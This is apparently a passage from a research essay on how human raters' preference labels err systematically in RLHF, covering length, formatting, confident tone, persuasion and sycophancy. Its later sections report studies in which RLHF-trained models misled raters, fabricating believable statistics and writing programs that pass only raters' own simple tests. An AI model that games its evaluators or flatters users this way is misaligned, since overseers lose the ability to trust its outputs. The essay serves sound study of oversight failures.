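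A difference between the two sides doesn't prove a bias. Pairs in which the correct answer is confident could simply be easier, and error rates of 10% and 40% are compatible with that. An error rate of 80% isn't, because difficulty alone can push raters to guessing but no further. (With many candidate features, a regression of errors on all of them replaces this one-at-a-time sorting.)

### Ten experts and 200 pairs of crystals

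A materials science study provides a careful example of the fifth step, testing whether raters err together. In *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to compare the same 200 pairs of crystals. For each pair, the experts saw diagrams of the energies that electrons in the crystals can have, and chose the crystal with the "flatter" band. Physicists associate flat bands with superconductivity and magnetism. The majority's choice matched a numerical score for flatness on 83% of the 193 pairs where neither the vote nor the score was tied.

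Did the remaining disagreement consist of scattered mistakes around the score? If two experts depart from it independently, at rates e₁ and e₂, they disagree with each other whenever exactly one of them departs. This happens with probability

$$e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1)$$

If both depart 20% of the time, for example, they should disagree on 32% of pairs. Among the ten experts, 44 of the 45 possible pairings disagreed less often than the formula predicted.

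That count isn't decisive, because experts who guess on the same hard comparisons will depart from the score together even if they share no criterion. Okabe and colleagues therefore grouped the comparisons by the gap between the two crystals' scores and applied the formula within each group. On average, experts still disagreed with each other 7.5 to 8.4 percentage points less often than predicted, depending on the number of groups. But even with ten groups, the score gap explained only 23% of the variation between comparisons, so much of the difficulty remained unmeasured.

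To deal with the rest, the team simulated experts who vote independently and find some comparisons harder than others. Each simulated comparison used the observed share of votes for the score's choice, with any share below 50% raised to 50%. Difficulty could therefore reduce experts to guessing but not make them favor the other option. In 400 simulations, the gap between predicted and observed disagreement averaged 3.6 points and never reached the 7.5 points seen in the real data. But the count of 44 out of 45 occurred in 4% to 9% of simulations, so difficulty alone could have produced it.

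The individual comparisons support the same conclusion. On six of them, at least eight experts expressed a preference and at most a fifth of those experts agreed with the score. The simulations produced 0.48 such comparisons on average and never more than four.

The same test works on preference labels, with gold labels in place of the score. In pool B, raters are wrong on 45% of labels, so independent errors would make them disagree on 49.5% of pairs. They disagree on 25%, a gap of 24.5 points. If accuracy on the misleading half is raised from 0.2 to 0.5, the pool still has hard pairs but no misleading ones. The gap then falls to 8 points, so the other 16.5 points can't come from difficulty.

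Okabe and colleagues also estimated how many labels were plain mistakes. They fitted a reward to some of a second, larger set of expert labels, then estimated what share of the other labels must have been reversed to explain the mismatches. The estimate was about 5% (95% interval 1% to 9%), whereas 21% of the votes collected with those labels went against the score. When they tested the method by reversing a known share of labels, true rates of 0, 5, 10 and 20% gave estimates of about 2, 4, 10 and 28%. The method covers only errors that the fitted reward can't explain. If all the experts shared a bias, the fitted reward would reflect it and the estimate would stay low.

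None of this shows that the experts were wrong. The score is a formula researchers designed, and Okabe and colleagues conclude that the experts noticed something real that it misses, such as bands that are flat over only part of their length. But the statistics would look the same if the experts shared a bias and the score were correct. The instructions may also have contributed to the disagreement. For the larger set of labels, the instructions defined a flatter band as one with a wider flat region, ideally isolated from other bands, and the score doesn't measure isolation. An AI model given the same images agreed with the experts on 25 of the 27 comparisons where their majority and the score disagreed. This makes it more likely that the experts were responding to something visible, but it doesn't show whether that was the right basis for their choices.

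### Experts who apply different standards

The procedure assumes that a correct verdict exists, but on some questions experts don't agree on what would count as an error.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written responses to fictional users with mental health problems. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists rated the responses on five-point scales with detailed descriptions. The team measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across eight criteria, and values below 0.40 count as poor. The lowest figure was for "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", meaning how clearly a response states the limits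 of what an AI can offer. Across all criteria, the psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about responses on attention-deficit disorder.

The disagreement had a consistent direction. Across all criteria, one psychiatrist (rater A) scored higher than another (rater C) in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. On the boundaries criterion, rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), and Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure that is zero when raters agree no more than they would by chance, was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative value to mean that when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low. They note that rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that rater A had given a 4, but this is close to rater C's 92% rate across all responses. The disagreement between the two seems to come more from using different parts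 of the scale than from ranking the responses in opposite orders.

A rater who is harsh on everything is equally harsh on both answers in a pair, so preference labels from comparisons largely don't need the correction for severity that ratings do. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish modeled 15 people's ratings of news summaries, with a severity term for each rater. Some raters were consistently stricter or more lenient than the others, and adjusting for this changed the ranking of the systems that had written the summaries. If the psychiatrists had compared pairs of responses, some of their disagreement would probably have disappeared.

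Some of the disagreement would have remained. In interviews, rater C explained that a response earned a high mark only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Given one response with the reminder and another with only the suggestion, rater C would prefer the first, while rater A might have no preference. No gold label can show which of them is wrong. A developer could instead ask whether each response contains a reminder and whether it suggests professional help. A third person can check both answers, but how much each should count remains a matter of judgement.

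### Answers made up on the spot

Raters may also have no settled view for a label to record. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once and given scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The team judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases and had formed one on the spot in 14. They selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common such ratings are across PRISM.

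Repeating items like this adds little work to the test and detects guessing well. If the historian chooses between the two proofs at random, her labels a month apart will match only half the time. But if she goes by the word "clearly", she will choose the same wrong proof twice, and repeating the item won't reveal the error. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that consistency checks cannot detect raters who interpret a criterion differently but apply their interpretations steadily.

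Inconsistent raters can also differ systematically from consistent ones. In PluriHarms, a second dataset, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. On pairs of prompts that differed only in wording, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. Part of the pattern could come from the limits of the scale, though, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Without gold labels for harm, it is also impossible to tell whether the new verdicts are more accurate than the old ones.

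Asking raters to explain their choices cannot replace these tests. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) had 50 people compare chatbot answers, then explain in writing why they preferred the one they chose. Four times per person, the page secretly presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants noticed only 9% of the swaps. Some defended the swapped answer using details found only in that answer, and their explanations were about as long as genuine ones. Participants may have noticed more than they reported, since 40% showed some awareness in a questionnaire or in their explanations. The answers also came from a general chat dataset, and an expert comparing two proofs might be more likely to notice a swap.

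Raters may not know what swayed them. Wu recounts an older experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Comparing error rates by position would have revealed this bias.

### Choosing gold labels

A developer with no gold labels might use existing reward models, which score answers, to produce them. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used preference dataset, with the rankings from eight leading reward models. For about 26% of the labels, at most three models matched the human choice, and for 7% none did.

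Some of those 7% are plainly human mistakes. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the label favoured an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a dog bed and toys. Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine 160 pairs, and their verdicts generally moved in the same direction as the models'. But like the original raters, these three worked without strict definitions of "better", so they may have shared the original raters' leanings.

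This approach is circular as a test for systematic error because reward models learn from preference labels. If raters favour a confident tone and the reward models have learned the same preference, the models will confirm the biased labels and flag the correct ones as errors. Using eight models reduces the risk from one model's quirks, but not from flaws in their shared training data. Yeh and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a set of AI-written ratings, as typical training data for such models. According to Wu, UltraFeedback contained a scoring bug that went unnoticed for months, and correcting the ratings would have changed the preferred answer in nearly half of its examples. Models trained on the faulty version could all have learned from the same wrong labels.

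High agreement between an AI judge and people doesn't remove the problem. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Elangovan and colleagues found that a model's agreement with the human majority (0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha) was as high as people's agreement with each other (0.70). But on the items where all five people gave the same label, the model's figure was only 0.83. The disputed items had made the model look closer to human performance than it was, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, even a random answer matches one of them.

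The errors in a good gold label should be independent of the raters' errors. Unit tests do well by this standard because their results don't depend on how confidently a program's accompanying explanation is written. They can miss rare bugs, but there is little reason to expect raters to favour those programs in particular. Proof checkers have the same advantage, but both methods apply only to answers that a program can run or verify.

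Experts without a time limit can judge far more kinds of answers, but they read the same prose as the raters and may be misled in the same ways. It gives some protection to have several experts judge the answers separately and write down the flaw they found before seeing anyone else's verdict. Other people can also check whether a recorded flaw is real.

A developer can also make a task hard by withholding information. The gold label comes from a source text or worked solution that the raters don't see. This gives reliable gold labels cheaply, even in subjects with few experts. But the difficulty may be of the wrong kind. Raters who can't see the source text lack a fact, whereas the historian has the whole proof in front of her and can't follow it. She may rely on tone more or less than someone who knows that a document is missing.

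Finally, a developer can write answers whose quality is known, for example by taking a valid proof and inserting a division by a quantity that may be zero. The gold label is then certain, as long as the original proof is valid and the change breaks it. If the developer writes each proof in both a confident and a hesitant tone, the four versions can be used to separate the effect of tone from that of correctness. Inserted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than the ones AI systems make, so the error rates may not carry over to real answers. This is probably the best of the four methods for learning which way raters lean, but unit tests or untimed experts are better for learning how often raters are wrong on a real dataset.

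Any of these gold labels will sometimes be wrong, and a wrong gold label looks just like a systematic error by the raters. Suppose raters have an accuracy of 0.9 on each of 200 pairs, but ten of the gold labels are wrong. On those ten pairs the raters will appear to have an accuracy of 0.1, as if something had misled nearly all of them. A developer should therefore recheck every pair on which raters almost unanimously contradict the gold label before concluding that the raters are biased. The developer should also recheck a random sample of the other pairs, because checking only the contradicted ones would miss cases where the raters and the gold label are both wrong, and so would overstate the raters' accuracy.

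## Finding the features that errors follow

If a recheck confirms the gold labels and the raters still share mistakes, the developer needs to find out which features predict those mistakes. One method is to run a regression on the existing labels. This requires no new labels and covers the whole dataset, but it can identify the wrong feature as the cause. The other method is an experiment that changes one feature of an answer, keeps its content the same, and measures how raters' choices change. An experiment can show that a feature causes errors, but only for the rewritten answers.

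### Regression on existing labels

Sorting errors by tone tests one feature at a time, while a regression tests many together. For each pair it uses the preference label, the gold label and a measurement of every suspected feature:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_c\,\Delta_c + b_1\,\Delta_1 + b_2\,\Delta_2 + \dots$$

Here P is the probability that the rater picks answer A, and Δ_c is 1 if only A is correct, −1 if only B is correct, and 0 otherwise. The other Δ terms measure how much longer, more confident or more heavily formatted A is than B, and b₀ measures any tendency to choose the answer shown first. This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward split into parts. For the raters imagined earlier, who add 0.5 for correctness and 0.8 for a confident tone, the regression should recover both numbers.

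A regression that omits correctness can show a bias that raters don't have. Suppose raters ignore tone, correctness adds 0.5 to the log-odds that they choose a proof, and the confident proof is the valid one in 80% of pairs. They will choose the confident proof 57% of the time, and a regression on tone alone will give tone a coefficient of 0.3. Adding correctness to the regression reduces that coefficient to zero. Public preference datasets rarely come with gold labels, so analysts tend to omit correctness or have an AI model estimate it.

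An estimate that contains mistakes only partly solves the problem. If 10% of the gold labels in this example are wrong at random, the regression gives tone a coefficient of 0.14 and correctness a coefficient of 0.33. The raters still ignore tone, but tone now helps predict which proofs are valid, beyond what the faulty gold labels can predict.

The effects of features that usually occur together are also hard to separate. If every confident proof is also the longer one, no regression can distinguish the effect of tone from that of length. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) regressed a reward model's scores on features of the answers and dropped any feature if the others explained more than 80% of its variation. This keeps the estimates stable, but the remaining features absorb the effects of those that were dropped, as well as those that nobody thought to measure. For instance,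 confident proofs may have a cleaner layout, and raters may be responding to that.

### Changing one feature at a time

To measure the effect of tone experimentally, the developer can write a valid proof and a broken one, each in a confident and a hesitant version. Half of the raters, chosen at random, compare the confident valid proof with the hesitant broken one, and the other half see the tones swapped. The imagined raters pick the valid proof 78.6% of the time when it is confident (log-odds of 1.3) and 42.6% of the time when it is hesitant (log-odds of −0.3). The effect of tone is half the difference between these log-odds, 0.8, and the effect of correctness is half their sum, 0.5. With 100 labels in each group, the developer would very likely detect the 36-point gap.

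Because raters were randomly assigned to versions, differences between the raters can't explain the gap, and neither can anything about the original proofs. But the rewriting could still have changed more than tone. For example, "I think" may mark the step the writer was least sure of, and deleting it removes information a careful reader could use.

The size of the effect also depends on how far apart the rewritten versions are in tone. If tone varies much less in the real dataset, it will account for fewer errors there, even if raters respond strongly to it in the experiment. A developer therefore also needs the regression to see how much a feature matters in the labels that will train the reward model.

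### Length

Regression could hardly separate a preference for quality from a preference for length in the labels from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Practising lawyers compared AI-written answers to legal tasks, such as analysing a deposition or revising an indemnification clause. A model wrote each answer under instructions to make it excellent, good or intermediate in analytical depth, precision and four other respects. The lawyers chose the answer of higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. But that answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so a lawyer who carefully judged quality would have produced nearly the same labels as one who always chose the longer answer.

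The team therefore reversed the lengths. Twelve of the lawyers repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the same excellent answer but a new version of the weaker one. A model generated the new version to be longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 700, the new version would have about 1,300. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

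To work out how much of the original preference was due to length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changed. The contribution of length is then half of the drop, or 13.3 points. The excellent answers had originally won 20.3 points more often than chance, so length accounts for about 66% of their advantage. The same calculation in log-odds gives 65%. With only 12 lawyers, the 95% interval is wide, from about 43% to 94%.

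Yang and colleagues caution that this is not necessarily a bias. Good legal work often covers edge cases, which takes space, so length and quality may rise together. The longer versions may also have contained useful analysis that the shorter ones lacked, in which case the experiment didn't hold content fixed. And "excellent" describes what the model was told to write and isn't a gold label, so a lawyer who preferred the longer version didn't necessarily err.

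The lawyers may have been using a rule of thumb, since the size of the length gap made little difference in the original comparisons. The better answer won 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. Lawyers who gave credit for each additional useful point would presumably have favoured the much longer answers more strongly. This is weak evidence, because the gaps also varied between tasks.

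### Formatting and vocabulary

Much smaller effects become measurable on arena websites, where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. Its regression has a separate term for each of 116 models. Without those terms, a strong model that happened to use a lot of bold text would make bold text look more persuasive than it is.

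The table shows how much a typical difference in each feature (one standard deviation) raises an answer's odds of winning. The first two columns of estimates use 137,113 votes and the last uses 127,092.

| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
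| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

An 11% increase in odds turns an even contest into a 52.6% chance of winning, so even the most influential kind of formatting changes few votes. The table also shows that testing features separately is misleading. Lists appear to matter when they are the only feature in the equation, but most of that effect comes from features that tend to accompany them, and the final estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Length had the largest estimate of any feature when it was added to the formatting features, but adding the language features shrank that estimate substantially, to 8.3% better odds for longer answers. Varied vocabulary increased the odds by 16.8%, more than any kind of formatting, and was nearly unrelated to length. Position had no detectable effect, with the first answer winning 49.94% of the votes.

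None of these estimates controls for correctness, so they show what wins votes but not which votes were mistaken. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking of models for formatting, length and language, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. But comparisons with outside benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better, possibly because the adjustment removed some real quality along with the bias.

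Formatting can cause errors only when the answers being compared are formatted differently, which is rare in some datasets. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), the use of bold and italics was relevant in 60% of comparisons from general arena data, 31% in MultiPref (a dataset with both expert and non-expert votes) and 2% in PRISM, which focuses on questions about values. An equally strong preference for bold text would therefore affect many labels in the arena data but almost none in PRISM.

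Asking raters what they care about can't replace these measurements. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a predictor that used the answers' features, their position and the models that wrote them got 65.6% of choices right. Accuracy was 65.5% when the weight of each feature could vary with a person's stated priorities.

### Confident tone

In an early experiment, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*) tested whether tone affects how people judge factual accuracy. They gave several models hidden instructions to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked whether each answer contained a factual error. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves as a reference.

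| Tone of the answers | Share with a factual error, according to crowd workers | Share with a factual error, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in the assertive answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but crowd workers reported errors in the assertive answers less than a third as often as in the cautious ones. Compared with the researchers, crowd workers reported 57% as many errors in the cautious answers and 9% as many in the assertive ones.

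The researchers checked only 300 answers across five kinds of instruction, so each percentage probably comes from about 60 answers, and the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could partly be chance. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so tone wasn't the only thing that changed. Still, if crowd workers had judged only the facts, their error reports should not have fallen while the researchers' rose.

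In a separate part of the study, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered an answer's overall quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt lowered it much less. One group of people scored the answers and another marked the errors, so the people giving scores may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and not minded much. Giving raters a fact-checking tool would help only with the errors they had missed.

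### Agreement with the user

AI models often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency known as sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines whether preference labels encourage it. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of answers from the Anthropic-HH dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out labels. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same dataset predicted about 72%.

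No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also helped an answer win. GPT-4 judged truthfulness, and its mistakes may have inflated the estimate for agreement. Users are often right, so if GPT-4 sometimes failed to recognise a true answer, the estimate for agreement would include some of the effect of truthfulness.

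A preference for agreement matters most when the user is wrong, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't an error. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated these cases in three datasets: Anthropic-HH, the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which collects comparisons from people in five countries. An AI model graded whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it, on a seven-step scale. Its verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers for 92% of the 299 answers checked.

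The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic-HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

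Overall, raters leaned only slightly towards agreement, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The breakdown is more informative. On moral and interpersonal matters, raters for Anthropic-HH rewarded agreement much less when the user's claim was invalid than when it was contested. Voters on Chatbot Arena rewarded it most when the claim was invalid. A developer who saw only the top row would consider Anthropic-HH the more sycophantic of the two datasets. (Some categories may contain little more than 100 comparisons, so individual figures could be well off.)

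People on Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, so this result fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that a rater who wrote the prompt will share its misconceptions. It doesn't test the conjecture, because the datasets also differ in topics, models and instructions to raters.

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the raters had not written the prompts. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they paired an answer that explained why the user was wrong with one that agreed convincingly. They generated 4,096 versions of each agreeing answer and used a reward model to pick the best. Five crowd workers compared each pair without internet access. The workers usually preferred the truthful answer, but less often for misconceptions that were harder for an AI model to recognise as false. They had no stake in the user's belief, so flattery can't have misled them.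 More likely, the argument for the false answer persuaded them.

### Persuasive arguments

AI models have since become very good at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI model, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who researched the issues beforehand and could win cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated subject did, and the AI models moved them by a further 4.6 points. In another experiment, an AI model was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to a charity.

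The advantage came largely from the amount of text. The models wrote 294 words per reply on average, compared with 54 for the debaters, and replied almost immediately. An AI model limited to human message lengths and writing speeds did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. So persuasiveness may be hard to separate from length in preference data. A developer who adjusts labels for length might also remove part of the effect of persuasion, and a measure of persuasion that doesn't control for length would partly measure length.

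These results are only indirect evidence about wrong labels. The participants were discussing policy, where there is no gold label, and a model can change someone's mind with accurate facts. They also heard from only one side, while a rater who compares two answers can see both, such as a false proof next to a valid one. The study does suggest that people who know less are more vulnerable to AI persuasion in particular. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants with less knowledge of the issue and 5.4 among those with more.

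### The rater's own state

Errors could follow the rater's working conditions as well as properties of the answers, such as length, tone and agreement. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain, for example after many prompts about abuse or suicide, start to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They haven't measured any raters. Their evidence for strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent and abusive material, and they say there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers.

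They do work out what would follow if the effect existed. In a hypothetical case where 20% of labels came from raters under strain, and strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer, the overall preference would shift by 3 points. Averaging would not remove this shift, even if raters chose independently, as long as the strain persisted and kept pushing choices in the same direction. If raters' moods instead varied around a stable norm, the effects would cancel like other random errors.

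The most direct of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions is that a rater's preference for supportive answers grows with exposure to distressing content. Only a company that holds records for individual raters can check this. It could add a term to the regression that lets the weight on emotional support change with the share of distressing prompts a rater has recently seen. Assigning prompts in random order would make this close to an experiment, because chance would decide how much distressing content came before each pair. Their planned pilot study would only test measures of emotional style in AI models' answers, and they acknowledge that it cannot show that raters' states caused that style.

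### When following a cue makes sense

Many of these features are merits. Headers help readers find their way through a long answer, and a longer legal analysis may deal with a problem that the shorter one missed. Raters who prefer such answers for those reasons aren't making a mistake.

Even when a gold label shows that the preferred answer was wrong, the rater may have behaved sensibly. Suppose the confident proof is the valid one in 69% of pairs. The historian, who can't check either proof, will be right 69% of the time if she always chooses the confident one and 50% of the time if she guesses. A rater who knows a little mathematics, and whose own check of the proofs is right 55% of the time, should also go by tone when the two conflict, assuming her mistakes are unrelated to tone. In log-odds, the evidence from tone is ln(0.69/0.31), or 0.8, and the evidence from her check is only 0.2.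 She should trust her check over tone only if the check is right more than 69% of the time.

But the strategy that makes each rater most accurate can make the majority label less accurate. Raters who always follow tone all err on the same 31% of pairs, so a majority vote of 101 of them is still right only 69% of the time. If 101 raters instead ignored tone and relied on their own checks, each would be right only 55% of the time, but their majority would be right about 84% of the time if they erred independently, because many of their errors would cancel out.

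Labels that follow tone alone contain no information about a proof's validity beyond what tone provides. A program that picks the more confident proof would give the developer the same labels without raters. A rater's weak check is more useful to the developer because it adds information about validity that tone can't provide.

Raters may also misjudge which cues are reliable. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, answers in complex, technical language contained fewer factual errors than answers in simple language (18.6% against 25.0%, by the researchers' count). Complexity was some evidence of accuracy, but crowd workers reported errors at nearly the same rate for both kinds of answer. Crowd workers trusted assertive answers, although these contained more errors. The samples were small, but they suggest that raters weren't simply following the best evidence available.

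A developer with gold labels can check this by running a second regression on the same features to predict which answer is correct, rather than which one raters chose. A feature that raters reward although it doesn't predict correctness is misleading them throughout the dataset. If it does predict correctness, raters may be right to use it, but their errors will still be concentrated in the pairs where it favors the wrong answer. The result holds only for answers like those in the sample. For example, a confident tone may be good evidence of correctness in proofs by mathematicians who hedge when they are unsure, but worthless in proofs by a model that has learned to write "clearly" in every one.

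## Which kind dominates when raters are beyond their competence

Raters who can't check an answer may guess or rely on a cue such as a confident tone, and measurements on hard tasks suggest that they do both. Individual labels are noisy, but raters also share a bias, often towards accepting whatever a model argues for. The size of this bias depends heavily on the answers being judged and the conditions under which raters judge them.

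### The same questions before and after training

Wen and colleagues measured how raters' accuracy changes when a model is trained to win approval. Raters judged answers the model gave to the same questions before and after RLHF. They didn't know which version had written an answer, and nobody judged the same question twice.

For the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team trained it against two reward models: a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on such arguments, given without a time limit, and a general one trained on 38,716 votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote solutions to algorithmic problems. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the team rewarded any program that passed the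 two easiest unit tests for its problem. This was meant to imitate raters, who in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

The reading raters were 35 freelancers from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question. The programming raters were ten students, mainly of computer science and electronic engineering, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Each group judged answers to 250 questions.

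| Task and reward | Raters' error before | Raters' error after | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two unit tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted as correct. The models barely became more accurate, but raters' approval of their answers rose by 6.0 and 9.4 percentage points on reading and 14.3 points on programs.

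Error rose for most raters, not just a few gullible ones. On the reading task, it rose for 71% of raters under the task-specific reward and 76% under the general one, and on the programming task it rose for nine of the ten students. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the increase either. The team hired 45 people for the reading task and dropped ten after a trial, especially those who blindly agreed with the model's arguments. An unscreened pool would probably have done worse.

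### Error rates above and near one half

Suppose a share c of the answers is correct, and a rater accepts a share g of all answers regardless of whether they are correct. She wrongly rejects some correct answers and wrongly accepts some incorrect ones, so her error rate is

$$c(1-g) + (1-c)g$$

A rater who can't tell which answers are correct will be wrong half the time if she flips a coin or if half of the answers are correct. The reading model was right about half the time, so such a rater would have been wrong about 50% of the time, however often she accepted its answers. To be wrong 58.5% of the time, raters have to find wrong answers more convincing than correct ones.

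That figure could still be partly luck. With 250 judgements, random guessers would come within about six points of 50% in 19 out of 20 experiments. The range is somewhat wider here because the team sampled some kinds of question more heavily than others and reweighted the results. The false positive rates are stronger evidence. They rest on about 100 wrong answers, and random guessers would accept 50% of those, give or take ten points. Raters accepted 65.1% and 70.2%. They could also answer "unsure", which counted as rejecting the model's answer, so guessers who used that option would have accepted fewer than half.

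Under the general reward, raters had an error rate of 48.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers. If half of the model's answers were correct, these figures imply that raters accepted about 74% of the correct ones. (This is rough, because the false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.) The raters could hardly tell correct answers from wrong ones. They mostly accepted the model's answers rather than guessing at random, and their error rate was near 50% because the model was wrong half the time.

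Raters' stated confidence also suggests that the arguments persuaded them. After the model was trained, raters on the reading task more often accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence. Their pay depended only on being correct, so they had no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence. Wen and colleagues call the confidence results preliminary.

### Programs that pass the raters' own tests

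On programs, the error rate of 45.7% and the false positive rate of 47.9% are about what guessing would produce. But the students in the study seem to have shared mistakes. Two students' verdicts on a program correlated at 0.63, while a student's verdict correlated at only 0.49 with the full set of unit tests.

If students made independent errors around the truth, their verdicts would correlate at 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. Differences in difficulty would raise that figure, because everyone does well on easy programs and badly on hard ones, but only to a limited extent. Suppose each student judges a certain program correctly with probability p. Two students then agree about it with probability p² + (1−p)², which is never more than p when p is between one half and 1. So if students are at least as likely to be right as wrong on every program, they can't agree with each other more often than they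 agree with the truth. The correlation between students, 0.63, then shouldn't exceed their correlation with the truth, 0.49, provided that they accept about as many programs as pass the full tests. (Accepting many more would also be a shared bias.) There were therefore probably some programs that most students misjudged. The study gives no margin of error for these correlations, so this conclusion is tentative.

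The likely cause is that students tested programs in similar ways. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with whether a program passed the two easiest unit tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct. In Wen and colleagues' examples, wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model passed all three to five of the student's tests. In one case, a student accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full unit tests, but caught the error in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3%.

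The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so students relied more on running tests. Additional students who also wrote simple tests would have made the same mistake.

On the reading task, the trained model's arguments were more consistent than the untrained model's, and its fabricated evidence was more believable. In one case it invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The untrained model also made things up, but sometimes they were nonsensical, and some of its arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

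### Flaws in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute how much this experiment reveals about ordinary RLHF. They had planned to build on the study and noticed that their copy of the reading model gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. They found a possible reason in the training code, which cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage at all. The policy usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't have identified it, so the policy could raise its reward only by making its answers sound better.

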